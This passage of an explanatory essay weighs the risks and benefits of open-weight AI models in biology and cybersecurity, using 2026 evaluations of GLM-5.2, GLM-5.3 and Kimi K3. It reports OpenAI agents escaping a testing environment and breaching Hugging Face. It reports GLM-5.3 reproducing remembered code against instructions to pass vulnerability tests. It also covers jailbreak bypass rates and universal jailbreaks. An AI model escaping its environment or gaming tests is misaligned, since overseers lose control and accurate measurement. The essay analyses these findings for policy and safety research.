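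GLM-5.2 is a more recent and more troubling case. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

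The missing refusals matter less than they seem to because, as CAISI notes, people who run the weights themselves can get around refusals anyway. A model that helps with dual-use biology may also simply be useful to biologists. The small gap in capability matters more, because it would remain even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse.

Closed models can be misused too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until their developers fix these vulnerabilities, an attacker who could use a closed model gains less from an open one.

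SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, though its staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests it has since moved toward the critics' position.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the Beam model's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited". Its biological evaluations compare Beam with 12 other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, at their highest reasoning settings. This is a reasonable way to measure what Beam adds for someone who can already download the others. But if those 12 models were already too dangerous, Beam could match them all and still receive the same rating. Only a fixed limit, or a comparison with conditions before those models were released, would reveal the problem.

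### Whether defense can keep up

The rising total would matter less if society could strengthen its defenses as fast as models improve, but Amodei doubts that it can in biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that a biological agent can spread by itself, while defenders have to quickly detect it and organize vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Defenders would be at a disadvantage even if both sides had the same model, because a model can help design a vaccine much faster than people can manufacture and distribute it.

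He also argues that a mismatch between ability and motive has protected society. The few people who could make such a weapon have usually spent years in training, have careers to lose and don't want to kill anyone. A model that patiently guides a less skilled person through each difficulty could give that ability to someone who does want to kill people.

Openness advocates usually reply that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs practical skill, equipment and materials, and can fail for lack of any of them. Kapoor and colleagues make this point in a note and suggest that stronger interventions may be available at later steps between getting information and carrying out an attack. For example, governments can require DNA suppliers to check orders, which works whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

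The laboratory trial supports this reply for novices using 2025 models. The reply is weaker for people who have some training and are stuck on one problem, a group the trial didn't test. The obstacles may also shrink as models get better at troubleshooting. The reply works only if suppliers check their customers, so anyone who uses it to justify open release has good reason to support strict checks. Amodei and the openness advocates could agree on those checks without resolving their other disagreements.

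### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers might avoid part of the dispute by publishing models trained without the most dangerous material. Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to share that knowledge but doesn't remove it. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, are fragile. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

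For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. It also remained effective when the researchers tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

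This is the most promising technical result for open release, but it has serious limits. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and an attacker can easily connect a downloaded model to a search tool. The largest open-weight models are more than a hundred times bigger than the ones in the experiment and may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which capabilities, so developers can't be sure what to filter. A strict filter might also make the model less useful to people developing vaccines.

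Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology consultancy that does alignment research, have explored modular training, which is meant to ease that last problem. The developer trains the model so that selected knowledge collects in a separate part of the network. Vetted scientists could use the complete model through a closed service, while everyone else could download a version with that part removed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested one such method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study from Anthropic's fellows program. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a standard unlearning method. The result is encouraging, but the model was tiny, and Tse and colleagues say researchers have so far demonstrated the modular approach only at small scale.

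Both methods also depend on other developers using them. Filtering a model offers little protection if people can download an equally capable unfiltered one, and a developer that filters may lose biologists as users to competitors that don't.

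## Cyberattacks and the evidence of 2026

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is even less promising as a defense against cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it. Once a model finds a flaw, one person can fix it and another can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in.

Critics and openness advocates therefore disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more when anyone can download the models, and less about what the models can do. An attacker needs only one way in, and nobody can watch what they do with a downloaded model. But defenders can search their own code first, and a software fix costs almost nothing to copy, unlike a vaccine.

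### The lag behind closed models

If open models trail closed ones by several months, defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in July 2026 and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

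AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. One set had 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could do to those that usually require ten years of security experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

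In the other tests, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. One attack requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

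The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. V4-Pro was much cheaper to run, though. AISI estimates that a long run on a network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

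The US testing center CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6 but far below that of the best closed models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent, according to CAISI.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 network steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if given initial access. Real networks can be much harder to attack than the simulated one, which had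 no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The research group Epoch AI has a newer estimate, based on an index that combines results from many hacking tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, released in August, scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't support the idea that open models have caught up, though the lag hasn't necessarily grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

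All these figures probably overstate how far behind an attacker with an open model is. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public versions have them on.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Z.ai called the capabilities emergent, but it had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it and the company strengthened its safeguards.

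Baptista and Chen say the safeguards consist of systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. None of these binds people who download the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over those people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use.

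The delay also gave defenders a little time. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in Apache projects. By August 18 it had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws on its register, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The low number is consistent with the normal practice of keeping a flaw private while maintainers work on a fix, but it also suggests that two weeks is a very short time to repair what such a model can find.

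Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result may overstate the model's ability, because known vulnerabilities in public code can appear in training data.

The security company Irregular found signs of such a problem in its own tests. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this is a reason to distrust such tests in general, not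 only Z.ai's scores.

Memory helps less in a long attack on an unfamiliar network. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 such scenarios, based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

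### Anthropic's report

The most alarming assessment came from Anthropic, a competitor. In April, it had given only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model unusually good at writing exploits. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance. On this test, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release was available to everyone less than five months later.

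Both models failed in nearly nine out of ten attempts, but an attacker can run the model again and needs only one attempt to work.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they conceded that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

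Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see a cheap open rival as dangerous. It also chose the tests and ran them on its own products. But the comparison of exploits does little to promote Anthropic, because in it a free model almost matched one that the company had kept from most of its customers.

CAISI, which does not sell AI models, had published its own assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking. That supports Anthropic's view that the release was a real step up from earlier open models. In July, Kimi K3, an earlier open model, had failed to gain full control of its target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20.

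Other testers support Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. The model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks. Neither CAISI nor Irregular has provided similar support for Anthropic's claim that Claude withstood the same methods.

The bypass rate matters little for skilled attackers, who can remove the refusals anyway. Better refusals would mainly have hindered people who lack that skill or who use the model through someone else's service.

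### What defenders gain

The best example for defenders of open-weight release is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which the Linux Foundation cited when it backed that month's industry letter. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped a testing environment. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

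Someone investigating a break-in has to show a model malicious code and ask how it works, and an attacker might ask the same thing. A filter that sees only the request can't reliably tell them apart. The open model was useful to the victim because it lacked the safeguards whose absence worries critics.

The breach also counts against the idea that keeping weights closed keeps people safe. OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved, but its agents still broke into another company. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions similar disclosures by Anthropic and independent researchers in the same weeks.

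But Hugging Face's experience is a weaker argument for publishing the next model. GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough for the investigation, so Hugging Face would have lost nothing if GLM-5.3 had been withheld. Developers of closed models could also approve defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. That works for a large company that has planned ahead, but a small one may discover in the middle of an attack that it needs approval.

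Security teams also often can't send private code, logs or reports of unfixed flaws to an outside company, and registration doesn't solve that problem. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that they can run an open model on their own machines, though they must then provide their own access controls and monitoring.

Open models might also ease the shortage of reviewers that Behlendorf described to Congress. AISI found that GLM-5.2 solved short hacking tasks for about $6 each, less than half of what Opus 4.6 cost. A review by such a model is better than no review, though it can't replace an expert's.

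People still have to check the results. Noze notes that in the original CyberGym research, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. A volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings may not want several hundred such reports.

Defenders don't always need published weights to scan for vulnerabilities. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and Anthropic's restricted program for Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A developer could run both kinds of program with a closed model. Publishing the weights lets people scan privately and without permission, which helps defenders a company would overlook and attackers it would reject.

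### When a fix helps the attacker

Behlendorf's argument that one fix benefits everybody holds only once people have installed it. Until then, attackers can use the published fix to find the vulnerability. In open-source projects, the changed code is often public before users receive the update. Working out an attack from that code used to take a lot of time and skill.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do that work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and passwords just by getting them to visit a malicious page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

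Mozilla has a professional security team for Firefox and ships updates every week, but few of the projects Behlendorf worried about have that kind of support.

Ament and colleagues say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but their experiments on Firefox cost more than $100,000. Part of that paid for a realistic offline copy of the environment, which a criminal might not need. Still, an unsophisticated hacker would have struggled to get this far alone. The $1,000 figure is the cost of an attack after someone competent has built the setup, and that person could then share or sell it.

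Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. The researchers warn that this offers little reassurance, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights of one candidate for such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

The experiment also improved Firefox, because GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw that the researchers reported to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 version. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall. They recommend that projects keep fixes private until release and release them faster. This is sensible advice, but it asks open-source developers to be somewhat less open just when openness is supposed to protect them.

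### Attacks so far

Laboratory tests show only what attackers could do with GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote in an August post quoted by traeai that the model was a step toward the "inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". In October, more than a month after the weights came out, he found little public evidence of serious attacks.

The most dramatic predictions, of disaster within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, look wrong. If it had immediately caused a huge wave of break-ins, people would have noticed the damage even without knowing which model was responsible.

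A month of silence is much weaker evidence about smaller or slower effects, because one would expect roughly the same silence whether attackers were ignoring the model or quietly learning to use it. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider has logs of what they did. Investigators may find the malicious code without being able to tell whether a person, an open model or a closed one wrote it. Victims often take months to discover a break-in and may never announce it.

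There is much better evidence of attackers misusing closed models than open ones. Anthropic has described criminals using Claude for hacking and extortion. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. These cases show that closed access doesn't keep attackers out. But they became public largely because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing, so closed models would account for more of the known cases even if attackers used open models just as often.

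The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks this visibility is itself a defense. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers could always open fake accounts and trick closed models into helping. But doing so risked leaving a record of their methods and targets, which seems to have limited how much they used AI. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers can retrain it to accept any request and run it in private.

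The argument is plausible, but Saxe infers the deterrent effect and doesn't measure it, and the Claude cases show that deterrence was never complete. Running GLM-5.2 privately also takes eight high-end Nvidia chips, by Saxe's own account, so many criminals would have to rent access from someone else, who could keep logs. Saxe expects black-market services to fill that need. Attackers may not have to wait for those services, since Epoch's researchers attacked Firefox through ordinary commercial providers, and no provider, including Z.ai, stopped them.

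Saxe wants defenders to get much wider access to the best closed models, even if some attackers gain it too, because he thinks that strong open models are already available and that defenders have to adopt AI faster. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. Critics could agree with him about monitoring and still object that each new open release makes the defenders' job harder.

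One reported attack may be an early example of what he fears. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But open-source agents are programs that can direct either open or closed models. The report also came out before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the attack can't have resulted from that release.
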